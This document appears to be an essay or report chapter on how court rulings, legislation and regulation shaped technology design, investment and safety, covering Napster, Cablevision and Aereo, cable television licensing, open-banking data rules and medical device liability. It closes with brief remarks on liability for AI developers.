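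Court records contain little about products that companies never built. Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, tried to learn about them by interviewing 31 chief executives, founders and vice-presidents from technology companies, record labels and venture capital firms. According to the abstract in Copyright Evidence's *Carrier (2012)*, he traced how innovators and investors reacted to the Napster injunction, which he treated as a natural experiment because it was the first court order to stop a peer-to-peer service.

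Carrier interviewed 31 people, including the founders of the file-sharing service AudioGalaxy and the music-storage service MP3Tunes, and Hilary Rosen, a former head of the record industry's trade association. TorrentFreak's *How Big Music Threatened Startups and Killed Innovation* reports that some interviewees described the funding of digital music after Napster as a "wasteland" and a "graveyard of music companies." Carrier concluded that the Napster decision and related lawsuits caused losses of innovation, venture capital, markets, licensing and "magic," according to *Copyright and Innovation* (Geist, 2012).

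Record companies also sued Napster's investors, arguing that they effectively controlled the company and were liable for its infringement. The investors settled in 2006 and 2007, after federal courts refused to dismiss the claims. *Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) cites an estimate that the settlements totaled at least $100 million. Like the engineers, investors in similar companies then had a legal reason to keep their distance, and they had to reconsider the usual ways they control the businesses they fund.

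The interviews are good evidence of how people in the industry explained their decisions, but weaker evidence of how much investment the lawsuits prevented, because the interviewees were recalling events from about a decade earlier and several had a personal stake in the dispute. Carrier also had no comparison group of start-ups that faced the same market without the same legal risk. This is a serious gap because the first Napster injunction came in July 2000, as the market for internet shares was collapsing. Venture investment of all kinds fell by almost 90% between 2000 and 2002, so music start-ups would have lost much of their funding even without the lawsuits.

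Steven Marks of the record industry's trade association disputed the conclusion in *Debunking the “Stifling Innovation” Myth*, pointing to vigorous licensing by large and small labels since the Napster decision and to heavy investment in music services. Carrier replied in *Copyright and Innovation* that Marks placed too much weight on old business models and was now praising technologies that the labels had tried to quash.

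Both accounts may be partly right, since licensed services could grow while unlicensed ones lost their funding. A licensed streaming service such as Spotify keeps music on its own servers, records what each customer plays and can remove a song at once, which gives it more control than Napster ever had. That control is legally safe for the company because it has the labels' permission. The labels charge a fee for that permission and can refuse to license a new service.

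### A copy for every subscriber

In 2006 Cablevision, a cable company in the New York area, announced a video recorder that needed no recording equipment in the customer's home. A subscriber pressed "record" on the remote control, and Cablevision's servers stored the program and played it back on request.

The servers received a continuous feed of every channel and buffered it for about a tenth of a second. If a subscriber had asked to record a program, the system copied it from the buffer to hard disk space that Cablevision reserved for that subscriber. If a thousand subscribers asked for the same program, the disks held a thousand copies.

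Television and film companies sued, arguing that Cablevision itself copied programs in the buffer, copied them again onto the disks and performed them publicly whenever a subscriber pressed "play." The trial judge, Denny Chin, agreed on all three points in 2007. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed him on all three in August 2008.

The appeals court held that the buffer kept each piece of a program too briefly to make a copy in the legal sense, and that the subscriber made the copy on the disk. Cablevision had built the system and chosen the channels, but the subscriber gave the command and the system carried it out automatically. The court compared Cablevision to a shop owner who lets customers operate a photocopier. In 2026 another appeals court reasoned similarly when it held that the user is the one who accesses a website through an AI agent. Eric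 Goldman draws this parallel in his comments on McCarthy.

The separate copies mattered most to the claim about public performance. Each playback went to one household from a copy that household had made, so the court held that it was not a performance to the public. If all subscribers had shared one stored copy, the film companies could have argued that Cablevision was performing it to everyone who watched. The film companies had not claimed contributory infringement, so the court did not have to apply the test from the Sony case.

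Remote recording had a practical advantage, since Cablevision did not have to install a disk recorder in each home or send a technician when one failed. Keeping a separate copy for each subscriber is much harder to justify on engineering grounds. If 100,000 subscribers record a program that takes up three gigabytes, separate copies fill 300,000 gigabytes, while a shared copy fills three. With a shared copy, each subscriber could still start, pause and delete the recording independently, because the system would only need to store who had asked for it and where each person had stopped. Separate copies do limit the damage when a disk fails, but a few backups would do the same far more cheaply.

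The duplication helped Cablevision offer the recorder without a license from each copyright owner, but it did not make anyone safer or change what viewers saw. Cablevision was a large, established company, so the ruling moved power from one group of established firms to another. It also helped start-ups that stored customers' files.

### An antenna for every subscriber

Aereo, a New York start-up, extended the idea to live television. For about $8 a month, subscribers could watch local broadcast channels over the internet. Aereo filled its premises with thousands of antennas, each about the size of a dime. When a subscriber chose a program, Aereo's system assigned one antenna to that subscriber alone and tuned it to the right channel. The system saved the program in a folder that only that subscriber could use, and began streaming from the folder a few seconds later. Aereo therefore sent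 each viewer a separate transmission from a separate copy, even when thousands were watching the same program.

The company had designed the system specifically to benefit from the Cablevision ruling, according to a press account that Lerner and Rafert quote. The plan worked at first, when the Second Circuit refused in 2013 to halt the service while the case was pending. Chin, by then an appeals judge, dissented. He called the system a sham and found no sound technical reason to use many tiny antennas instead of one large one.

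Chin was largely right on that point. A remote antenna is useful to someone who lives behind a tall building, since the company can put it where reception is good. But a single antenna can receive a channel for any number of viewers, and a server can then copy the signal as often as necessary. Using thousands of antennas added hardware and electricity costs without improving the picture, and served mainly to make each transmission look private.

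In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Aereo. The majority compared the company with cable television systems, which Congress had brought within the Copyright Act in 1976. Subscribers and broadcasters could not see whether Aereo used one antenna or thousands, and the majority thought the difference was irrelevant to Congress's aims. It therefore held that Aereo itself performed the programs, and did so publicly. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that subscribers chose the programs and Aereo only supplied automatic equipment. He warned that a "looks-like-cable-TV" standard would cause confusion for years.

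Aereo suspended its service within days and filed for bankruptcy in November 2014. Broadcasters kept their power to demand payment from companies that retransmit their channels. The majority said it was not deciding how the law applied to remote storage and cloud computing. But the decision made designs based on the Cablevision ruling riskier, because a company could no longer be sure that a court would accept its technical distinctions.

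### Venture investment after the Cablevision ruling

Unlike Carrier's study, *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud* (Lerner, 2011) had a comparison group. It examined whether American cloud computing companies attracted more venture capital after the Cablevision ruling in August 2008. Josh Lerner, an economist at Harvard Business School, reasoned that the ruling would make investors worry less about lawsuits over the files that customers stored on a company's servers.

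Lerner identified 243 venture-funded cloud companies and compared those in the United States with those in the European Union, where the ruling had no force. For each quarter from 2006 to 2010, he calculated the share of venture investment in information technology that went to cloud companies.

| | Before the ruling | After the ruling | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.19% | 6.35% | 3.16 |
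| European Union | 1.17% | 1.76% | 0.59 |
| Difference | | | 2.57 |

The last figure is Lerner's estimate of the ruling's effect. His method, difference-in-differences, assumes that without the ruling the American share would have risen by as much as the European one. He converted the result into about $730 million of extra investment over two and a half years. Other versions of the calculation gave between $728 million and $1.3 billion.

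Several checks support his conclusion. He found no similar increase for American internet companies in general. In their later version of the study, Lerner and Rafert found that the share prices of 25 listed American companies with cloud businesses rose 1.2% to 1.4% more than expected over the two days around the ruling. Investment also grew more in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, the states where the decision was binding.

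The European comparison is fragile, however. Cloud companies in the whole European Union received an average of $7 million a quarter before the ruling, about the size of one early investment in a start-up. A few deals could therefore change the European trend considerably. The main calculation also uses only 40 observations, one for each of the two regions in each of 20 quarters.

The dollar estimates also depend on what would have happened without the ruling. Actual investment in American cloud companies rose from $131.0 million to $184.7 million a quarter, a total increase of $537 million over the ten quarters. Even the lowest estimate of the ruling's effect is larger than that, which implies that investment would have fallen to about $112 million a quarter without the ruling. The highest estimate implies a fall to about $58 million. Some decline is plausible because the financial crisis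 began at the same time, but it is hypothetical and can't be observed.

Cloud computing was also growing quickly for other reasons. Techdirt's *Study Shows How SOPA/PIPA Will Harm Investment In Key Innovations*, a generally sympathetic report, raised the possibility that the study had measured this growth instead of an effect of the ruling. Lerner's method of choosing companies makes the problem worse. He searched business descriptions for the word "cloud" and added names from lists that mostly dated from 2009 to 2011, so he could easily have missed a company that did similar work in 2006 under another name and closed before the term became popular.

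The result also depends on which companies are included. When Lerner added firms that sold software, hardware or computing platforms "as a service," the effect was no longer statistically significant. He had expected this, because such firms rarely store other people's copyrighted material. Four years later, Lerner and Rafert tested each type of company separately. They found a significant increase for companies that rent out storage and computing power, but not for software services. This fits the theory. They also found a significant increase for platform companies, which the first study had expected the ruling to affect only indirectly.

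The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, paid for the original study. Its members included Google, Microsoft and Red Hat, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Seen Boosting Cloud Computing Investment* (2011), and some of them stood to gain from narrower copyright liability. The study appeared while Congress was debating two bills against online piracy, and opponents included it in a collection of lobbying material that Protect Innovation published. Lerner disclosed the funding. The sponsorship is a reason to want a replication by researchers without such a sponsor, though it does not make the figures wrong.

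Lerner and Rafert also studied French and German rulings against online video recorders. A Paris court stopped the service Wizzgo in 2008 and ordered it to pay more than €440,000. In 2011, a Dresden court reasoned much as the Second Circuit had, accepting that users of the German service Save.tv made their own copies. But Save.tv still needed a license to retransmit the programs, and the broadcaster RTL could refuse one.

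The paper reports that cloud investment in France and Germany fell relative to the rest of the European Union. This relative decline reflects growth elsewhere in Europe, because French and German cloud companies had received no venture money in the periods before the rulings and their funding could not have gone down. The estimates are therefore weak support for the American result.

Lerner and Rafert acknowledge that more investment does not necessarily benefit the public. They could not measure what large companies spent, or whether film studios and broadcasters produced less because they had lost some control over their work. They also measured the amount invested, not the designs it paid for, so a dollar spent on duplicate copies of the same program counted as much as one spent on better security.

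## Cable television and bank data: when a legislature or regulator wrote the rule

Congress wrote the 1976 rule that defeated Aereo because the Supreme Court had twice refused to apply the Copyright Act of 1909 to cable television. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014) explains that the new act rejected the Court's reasoning and redefined "perform" to cover companies that retransmit programs. In banking, Congress passed a short provision in 2010 on customers' access to their own records and left a regulator to work out the details. Congress and the regulator could each design a system for a whole industry, which a judge deciding one dispute cannot easily do.

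### Why a cable company did not "perform"

The Fortnightly Corporation ran cable systems in Clarksburg and Fairmont, two West Virginia towns where hills blocked most television signals. Its hilltop antennas picked up five stations 52 to 82 miles away, and its cables carried the signals to subscribers for a flat fee of $3.75 to $5 a month. In 1960 about 13,000 of the towns' 20,500 households subscribed. United Artists, which had licensed films to the five stations but not to Fortnightly, sued. Two lower courts held that Fortnightly was performing the films in public without permission.

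The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by five votes to one in *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists Television, Inc.* (1968). The appeals court had asked how much Fortnightly did to bring the films to viewers. The justices rejected that test because it could make landlords who put up shared antennas, and even television manufacturers, liable for infringement. They asked instead what function the cable system served. Courts had long held that broadcasters perform and viewers do not. A family that put an antenna on a hill and ran a cable to its house would still be a viewer, and so would neighbors who shared the cost. The only difference in Fortnightly's case was that a business owned the antenna. Fortnightly also carried every program unedited, while broadcasters choose what to show.

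The Court agreed that it had to read the 1909 act in light of new technology rather than strictly literally, as earlier judges had done when they extended "perform" to radio stations. The result depended on which older activity cable most resembled. Justice Fortas, in dissent, instead compared a cable company to a hotel that piped a radio broadcast into its rooms, which the Court had held in 1931 was performing the music. He could see no difference between the two, but he thought the usual methods of interpretation did not suit the problem and wrote that using them was "like trying to repair a television set with a mallet."

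The government's lawyer had suggested a compromise in which cable systems would count as performers but would have an implied license within each station's normal reception area. The majority replied that this was a job for Congress.

An appeals court then tried a similar compromise, ruling that cable systems could carry local signals freely but infringed copyright when they carried distant ones. One of the systems in the case brought Los Angeles programs 600 miles to Farmington, New Mexico, although 113 other stations were at least as close. In *Teleprompter Corp. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc.* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected the distinction by six votes to three because distance did not change what the equipment did.

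Copyright owners had argued that imported programs would reduce what they could charge local stations for reruns. The Court answered that advertisers pay for audiences, so a station with more viewers could pay more for its programs. That answer was weak, since a Los Angeles car dealer gains little from viewers in New Mexico, and the appeals court had seen no evidence that such advertisers would pay extra. But the justices said that lawsuits under a statute more than half a century old could not control these commercial relationships, so their decision did not rest on the economics.

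### A license that copyright owners could not refuse

Cable had about 650,000 subscribers in 1960, 4.5 million in 1970 and nearly 10 million in 1975. Paying no copyright fees helped, but cable companies could not carry whatever they liked. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, asserted authority over cable in 1966. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *The Cable and Satellite Carrier Compulsory Licenses* (1992), the FCC saw cable as a competitor to the broadcasters it favored. Its procedures effectively froze imports of distant signals until the early 1970s. In 1972 it set quotas and let stations in the larger markets require cable systems to black out programs to which the stations had bought exclusive rights. The FCC thus gave broadcasters much of the protection that the Supreme Court had refused them.

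The Copyright Act of 1976 made cable companies liable for retransmission but gave them a compulsory license. Under such a license, the copyright owner cannot refuse permission and the law sets the price. A cable company pays the Copyright Office twice a year, and a separate body divides the money among the owners, so the company does not have to negotiate with the owner of every film, song and sports event that a station might show.

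Small systems paid under a simpler formula. Larger systems paid a percentage of their receipts from subscribers for each distant station, with an independent station counting as one unit and a network affiliate as a quarter of a unit. The table shows the original rates for a hypothetical system that took in $1 million over six months.

| Distant station | Units | Rate per unit | Royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
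| First independent station | 1 | 0.675% | $6,750 |
| Second independent station | 1 | 0.425% | $4,250 |
| Network affiliate | 0.25 | 0.425% | $1,062.50 |
| Total | 2.25 | | $12,062.50 |

A system that carried only local stations still owed a minimum fee. The license also affected design, because a cable company lost its protection if it deliberately changed the programs or replaced the commercials, even though the technology to insert its own advertisements already existed.

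The cable and film industries negotiated the fee formula, and the Copyright Office credits their agreement with getting the whole act through Congress. They tied the royalties of larger systems to the FCC rules in force on April 15, 1976. The FCC abolished its quotas and blackout rules in 1980, but cable companies still had to consult them to calculate their royalties. The body that distributed the royalties then set a much higher rate, 3.75%, for stations that the old quotas would have excluded. In the example, adding one more independent station of that kind would cost $37,500, more than three times the combined cost of the other three stations.

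The license protected cable companies, the newcomers of 1976, better than it protected later entrants. Satellite companies had to wait until 1988 for their own license. Internet video companies grew through private contracts. The U.S. Copyright Office, in its *Satellite Home Viewer Extension and Reauthorization Act Section 109 Report* (2008), took this growth as a sign that compulsory licenses were becoming harder to justify, and it later recommended phasing them out. Cable companies objected. Their trade association called the license far superior to any alternative for serving more than 60 million households, according to Next TV's *Copyright Office*. The license now gave an established industry a cost advantage, though a modest one, because by 2008 distant stations made up only a tiny part of what cable companies offered.

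### From shared passwords to access tokens

Cable licensing was mainly about money. Access to bank accounts raises the same question of who pays, but it can also expose customers to theft.

Budgeting apps, lenders and payment services often need to read a customer's account. Many use a data aggregator, a company such as Plaid that connects apps to thousands of banks. In the older method, known as screen scraping, the customer gives the aggregator the username and password for the bank's website. The aggregator's software logs in as the customer and copies the balance and transactions from the page. The aggregator keeps the password so it can log in again, sometimes several times a day.

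A password usually opens the whole account, so an app that needs only a balance can see much more, and a thief who breaks into the aggregator's systems may be able to move money. The bank sees a login from an unfamiliar computer and can't easily tell an aggregator from a criminal. A customer who wants to cut off one app has to change the password, which cuts off every other app too. Scraping is also unreliable, because a change to the bank's web page can make the software misread a figure or stop working.

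With an access token, the customer never gives the password to the app. The app sends the customer to the bank's login page, where the customer chooses which accounts to share. The bank then issues a token, a long string of characters that works only for the chosen data and often only for a limited time. The aggregator presents the token to an interface the bank built for software. The bank can log each request and cancel one app's token without affecting the others. A stolen token is still dangerous, but a thief can do less with it than with a password.

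Tokens also give the bank more power over the app. A scraper could use the same web page as any customer, whether or not the bank approved. An app that depends on the bank's interface needs the bank to issue the token, keep the interface running and offer acceptable terms.

Banks and aggregators began making this change years before any federal rule required it. Some large banks slowed or blocked scrapers in 2015, and banks could also threaten to sue under anti-hacking laws. The Financial Data Exchange, an industry group founded in 2018, developed a common technical standard. The improvement in security therefore could not be due entirely to a later regulation.

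### Sixteen years of Section 1033

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, requires banks to give customers certain data about their accounts on request. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* notes that this duty is subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the same law created. Section 1033 does not mention passwords, tokens or fees.

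The CFPB issued its rule, *Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024), fourteen years later. It required banks to build interfaces for authorized third parties and barred them from charging for access. Banks could not let third parties log in to these interfaces with a customer's password. Third parties could collect and keep only the data they reasonably needed for the service the customer had requested, and had to renew the customer's permission every year. The rule did not ban scraping outright. It exempted banks with assets of $850 million or less, and its deadlines for covered institutions ran from April 2026 for the largest to April 2030 for the smallest.

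On paper, this combined a safer design with protection for newcomers. A bank could refuse access for genuine security reasons, but it could not use its control of the interface to charge a fee.

A group of banks immediately sued in Kentucky, arguing that the bureau had exceeded its authority. According to Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration*, the bureau's new leadership, appointed under President Trump, asked the court in May 2025 to strike down the rule, then in July asked instead for a pause so that it could write another. American Banker's *CFPB to issue 'interim' final rule on 1033 open banking* reports that a trade association of fintechs, technology companies that offer financial services, joined the case to defend the 2024 version.

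Between those two requests to the court, JPMorgan Chase told aggregators it intended to charge them for data. Plaid agreed to pay in September 2025, and by November the bank had agreements with the aggregators that made most of the data requests. The bureau's retreat seems to have made it easier for the bank to demand fees, although the first compliance date was still months away and the bank might have tried anyway.

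In August 2025 the bureau reopened four questions: who may represent a customer, whether banks may charge, how to protect the data, and who is liable when something goes wrong. The first question arises because Dodd-Frank defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. If the bureau limits "representative" to people with a strict legal duty of loyalty, such as trustees, many apps could lose their right to the data. A company whose AI agent reads bank accounts would face the same problem, since the software is not an agent in the legal sense.

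The first deadline passed on April 1, 2026, with no effect, because a federal court had barred the bureau from enforcing the rule while the bureau reconsidered it. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) describes the rule as existing on paper but not in practice. The bureau had planned a fast rewrite without a new round of public comment, but returned to the full procedure in January, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reported that the bureau sent a proposal to the White House for review in August. The bureau had apparently not published the proposal by early December.

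The new version may let banks charge for requests beyond a free allowance, according to a law firm's analysis cited in PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*. Such a fee would influence how engineers design apps. Suppose a bank allows 30 free requests per customer each month and charges one cent for each one after that. An app that checks a customer's balance every six hours makes 120 requests in a 30-day month and owes 90 cents. With a million customers, it owes $10.8 million a year. If it checks once a day it owes nothing, but its low-balance warnings may arrive too late to prevent an overdraft. An AI agent that checked the balance before every purchase could also become expensive to run.

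Banks can reasonably argue for some charge, because secure interfaces cost money and a price per request discourages aggregators from collecting data that nobody is using. But a fee above the bank's cost would also burden apps that compete with the bank's own services, and a large aggregator can probably bargain for better terms than a new one. PYMNTS's *Small Banks Brace for Big Bills in Open Banking Reset* warns that the cost of compliance may fall disproportionately on small banks.

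### Slower, and no harder to capture

In these two fields, the legislature and the regulator took longer than courts, although critics of making rules through lawsuits often say that courts are slow and that legislatures should decide.

| Process | Began | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fortnightly* | 1960 | Supreme Court ruling in 1968 | 8 years |
| *Teleprompter* | 1964 | Supreme Court ruling in 1974 | 10 years, including a pause to wait for *Fortnightly* |
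| Revision of the Copyright Act | 1955 | Act passed in 1976, in force from January 1978 | 21 years to pass |
| Section 1033 | 2010 | Rule issued in 2024, not enforceable as of late 2026 | 14 years to issue |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Congress, which was rewriting all of copyright law, though cable was one of the main obstacles to passing the new law. The House removed a detailed cable provision from its bill in 1967 after a dispute over which committee should handle the subject, and later bills also stalled.

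Litigation over bank data also continued after the regulator wrote a rule. The banks' suit stopped the 2024 rule before its first deadline. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts expect either banks or fintechs to sue over the next rule, depending on how it treats fees.

Established firms also had plenty of influence outside the courtroom. The FCC protected broadcasters from cable for years, and the two industries that negotiated the 1976 royalties had no reason to provide for competitors that did not yet exist. The bureau changed its position on bank fees after a change of president, though the statute had not changed. Precedent and the duty to give reasons leave judges less free to change position from one year to the next.

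Congress's compulsory license, however, let cable systems keep running and required them to pay copyright owners. The courts could not have produced that compromise, because a ruling for either side would have given it everything. The Supreme Court's refusals to hold cable companies liable probably helped bring the compromise about. While the companies owed nothing, copyright owners had a strong reason to accept a modest royalty, and the debate in Congress moved faster after *Teleprompter*.

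The effect of delay therefore depends on who can carry on with business while lawmakers or regulators deliberate. Cable companies could retransmit programs without paying royalties until 1978, so delay helped them and hurt the copyright owners. Delay also helped aggregators while they relied on scraping, because they could reach the data without a bank's consent. Once they moved to tokens, delay favored the banks, which could set a price while the bureau reconsidered its ban on fees.

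## Medical implants and scanners: what liability did to device design

Lerner's figures for cloud companies show where investors put their money after a ruling, but not whether anyone was safer. Economists have come closer to measuring safety in research on medical devices. The law there is product liability, which lets injured people sue the companies behind a defective product. State judges developed most of it case by case, so courts did not have to fit an old statute to a new machine. Unlike statutory damages, product liability ties what a company owes to the injuries its products cause, so a company can cut its legal costs by preventing injuries. Liability should therefore be at least as likely to lead to safer design here as anywhere else.

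### Five cents' worth of Teflon

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its implant in 1983, and surgeons liked it. Several years later they noticed that the implants were breaking into fragments and that patients were losing bone. Facing many lawsuits, Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990.

Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the Teflon, about five cents' worth per implant. They and their spouses filed 651 suits, as the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo recount in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019). DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million, while its sales of the Teflon had come to a few thousand dollars. The House Judiciary Committee's 1998 report on the *Biomaterials Access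 Assurance Act*, a bill to protect such suppliers, gives lower figures of several million dollars in legal costs and less than $100 in sales. By either account, DuPont spent thousands of times what it had received for the material.

DuPont won because courts rarely hold the seller of a general-purpose material responsible for what another company makes from it, unless the material itself is defective. But other suppliers gave more weight to the legal bills than to the victories. Patients were also suing silicone suppliers over breast implants, and the implant market was worth only about 0.005% of what polymer makers earned from other industries. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In a survey for the device industry's trade association, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because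 they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why a supplier might leave the market instead of raising its price. Suppose the most that implant makers would pay for a unit of material varies evenly from nothing to $1. At a price of p dollars, a share 1 − p of them will buy. If each sale also brings an expected legal cost of l dollars, the supplier's profit is

(p − l)(1 − p)

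which is highest at p = (1 + l)/2. With no legal risk, the supplier charges 50 cents and half the implant makers buy. With an expected legal cost of 40 cents, it charges 70 cents and 30% buy. Once the legal cost reaches $1, no price is profitable and the supplier leaves.

By Galasso and Luo's figures, DuPont's legal costs came to hundreds of dollars per implant. Some implant makers might have paid that much for a material they could not replace. But supplier and customer would have had to agree on the size of the risk, which was very hard to estimate after Vitek's collapse, and then negotiate a special contract for very small sales. Many of the suppliers that stayed demanded such contracts, which required customers to cover the supplier's legal losses and to prove in advance that they could pay.

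### Fewer patents on implants

To measure the effect on new devices, Galasso and Luo sorted American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into 2,696 narrow technical categories. They compared categories in which at least 80% of the patents concerned implants with all the others. They left out jaw and breast implants because those implants' failures could themselves have discouraged inventors.

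From 1990 onwards, implant categories averaged 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 they would have averaged if they had kept pace with the other categories, a shortfall of 36%. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. The gap was about four times as large in 1995 as in 1990, which fits with suppliers withdrawing gradually.

Patenting might also have fallen because patients lost confidence in implants or because implant makers feared being sued themselves. Galasso and Luo tested these explanations by comparing American firms with foreign ones. Both sold to American patients under American liability law, but foreign firms could more easily buy materials abroad. Patenting fell significantly more among American firms. Hospital records also showed no significant drop in implant operations relative to other procedures. The loss of suppliers was therefore probably an important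 cause, though not necessarily the only one.

The decline affected valuable inventions as well as minor ones. It affected firms of every size, but the six largest less than the rest, probably because they could afford to insure their suppliers or find materials overseas. Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants also fell, by about half in Galasso and Luo's preferred estimate. Suppliers, including DuPont, patented as many new polymers as before. The lawsuits against suppliers therefore reduced innovation mainly among the suppliers' customers, including many that made neither jaw nor breast implants.

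Whether patients were worse off is less clear. Galasso and Luo valued the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they call the calculation illustrative, and it does not fully count the injuries avoided because bad devices never reached the market. The study is strong evidence that liability made implants scarcer, but it did not measure whether the remaining implants were safer.

### Congress lowers the cost of winning

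Congress passed the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act* in August 1998. Under the act, a company that supplies materials or parts for an implant is not liable for harm from the implant unless it made or sold the implant, or delivered something that did not meet the contract or specifications. The supplier can ask the judge to dismiss the case before the costly exchange of evidence begins, and the judge decides mainly from written statements. The patient must normally sue the manufacturer as well. The act does not apply to claims that silicone in a breast implant caused harm.

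Courts had already protected most suppliers, so the main change was that a supplier could win quickly and cheaply. DuPont's losses had come from defending cases it won. Calfee and Craswell's model of deterrence leaves out this cost, because in it only companies held liable have to pay.

Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers* reported only a modest improvement in supply a year after the act. Implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices four or five years after the act. Galasso and Luo treat this as suggestive evidence of the act's effect, since implant makers had also been looking for other materials and offering suppliers better contracts.

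Critics of the bill objected that when a manufacturer goes bankrupt, injured patients may have nobody left to sue. Making suppliers liable in that situation may also keep some dangerous products off the market, because a supplier that expects to pay for injuries will charge more for its material. But this works well only if the supplier can tell dangerous products from safe ones. A Teflon maker knows little about jaw surgery, so it is likely to raise its price for every implant maker or stop selling to all of them. The act keeps suppliers liable if their material fails to meet its specifications, which is something they control.

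### Overdoses and safer scanners

In October 2009, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT scans because it had changed a scanner's settings by mistake. The New York Times published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years. The FDA identified about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals, but concluded that the scanner makers, GE and Toshiba, had not broken its rules.

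To measure how manufacturers responded, *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared eight patent categories for reducing radiation risk with 132 other categories for the same kinds of machine, from 2005 to 2015. From 2010, the eight categories averaged 1.78 more patents a year than the expected 1.63, or about 110% more. Some of that difference could come from companies moving researchers away from other scanner projects. Comparisons with more distant technologies, such as ultrasound and implants, gave smaller increases of 36% to 87%.

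FDA filings for new diagnostic devices that use radiation also rose by about 30% relative to other devices, and most of the increase came from products whose safety summaries mentioned "dose".

Some of the new features were simple, such as a display of the dose and a warning when it passed a set limit. Others, such as iterative reconstruction, required a different way of making the image. The computer starts with a rough picture and corrects it repeatedly, which can reduce the dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known the method since the 1970s but had shelved it because one slice of an image took about 45 minutes to compute. Even on modern computers it was slower than the usual method, and the pictures looked unfamiliar to radiologists. One industry insider told Galasso and Luo that doctors had mainly wanted to "see more stuff" before the scandal.

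Liability law did not change in 2009, so the study mainly shows what happens when buyers become more worried about a danger. Hospitals and clinics performed about 20% fewer high-radiation scans on Medicare patients than expected from the trend in other scans. They also became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. Hospital managers may have wanted safer scanners partly to avoid lawsuits, but the study can't separate that motive from patients' fears. Patents and product filings also don't show how much radiation patients received.

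The changes also favored the largest established manufacturers, which were best placed to develop and sell the new, safer scanners. Patents on reducing radiation risk rose by 280% among the five largest firms and by 110% among smaller ones. There was weak evidence that more new firms entered the market, but the largest firms' market shares grew between 2011 and 2013.

### How much liability is too much

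The implant and scanner studies each follow one sudden event. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore looked for a general pattern among large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Higher expected liability costs were associated with more product innovation when those costs were low to moderate, but with less when they were very high. For the average company in the sample, liability costs raised research spending, relative to the company's size, by an estimated 15%.

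This pattern is plausible because a company facing a modest legal bill can reduce it by improving the product, while one facing an enormous bill may do better to drop the product. But Viscusi and Moore compared different companies and did not measure the effects of a change in the law. A company that develops many new products may spend more on both research and liability insurance, even if neither causes the other. Research spending can also fund features unrelated to safety.

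*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) provides more direct evidence by matching lawsuits with product launches at leading medical device firms. After litigation, defendants introduced fewer new products, and so did other firms that made the same type of device. The decline did not spread to other types of device, and the firms did not patent less. Litigation also appeared to lead these firms to develop safer devices.

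*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for advanced AI, reviews the product liability literature and reports, however, that greater liability sometimes has little or no effect on safety. It also points out that companies tend to take too little care when customers can't tell how safe a product is, which gives liability more potential to improve safety in those cases.

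### Why scanner makers redesigned and suppliers left

| | Suppliers of implant materials | Makers of CT scanners |
|---|---|---|
| The harm | Implants failed years after surgery, for reasons surgeons had not expected | Too much radiation, which a scanner can measure and display |
| Power to prevent it | Little, because other companies designed the implants | Considerable, through software and image processing |
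| Cost to the company | Legal bills far larger than sales | Limited disruption to an important business |
| Response | Many stopped selling | Warnings and lower-dose imaging |

The comparison suggests that legal or public pressure is most likely to produce a safer design when the harm is clear and the company under pressure can both prevent it and afford the damages. The two episodes differ in all three conditions, so we can't tell from them which matters most. The pressure on scanner makers also came more from worried customers than from lawsuits.

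These conditions also apply to pre-AI statutes, although statutory damages give a company less reason to prevent harm. The cost of winning a case, which drove DuPont out of the implant market, matters under any law.

Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where suppliers might withdraw as DuPont did. Many AI agents come from small companies that rent a model from a large developer. If people injured by an agent sued the developer because the small company could not pay, the developer might stop serving the riskiest uses. But a model developer has more control than a Teflon maker, because it can train the model to refuse certain actions and can monitor for misuse. Liability could therefore lead it to prevent the harms it can foresee.

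Recent economic models also find that the effects of liability depend on circumstances. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), making the AI model's provider liable encourages spending on safety but also lowers profits, which leaves less money for it. Safety spending rises on balance if companies can do enough to reduce the cost of accidents. In one version, the provider charges its customers more and safety does not change. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, find that liability for a company that operates an AI system can make sense only if it leads the company to monitor the system. Chen and coauthors find that damages above the actual harm can discourage companies from giving AI products too much autonomy, but that regulation may work better against extreme risks.

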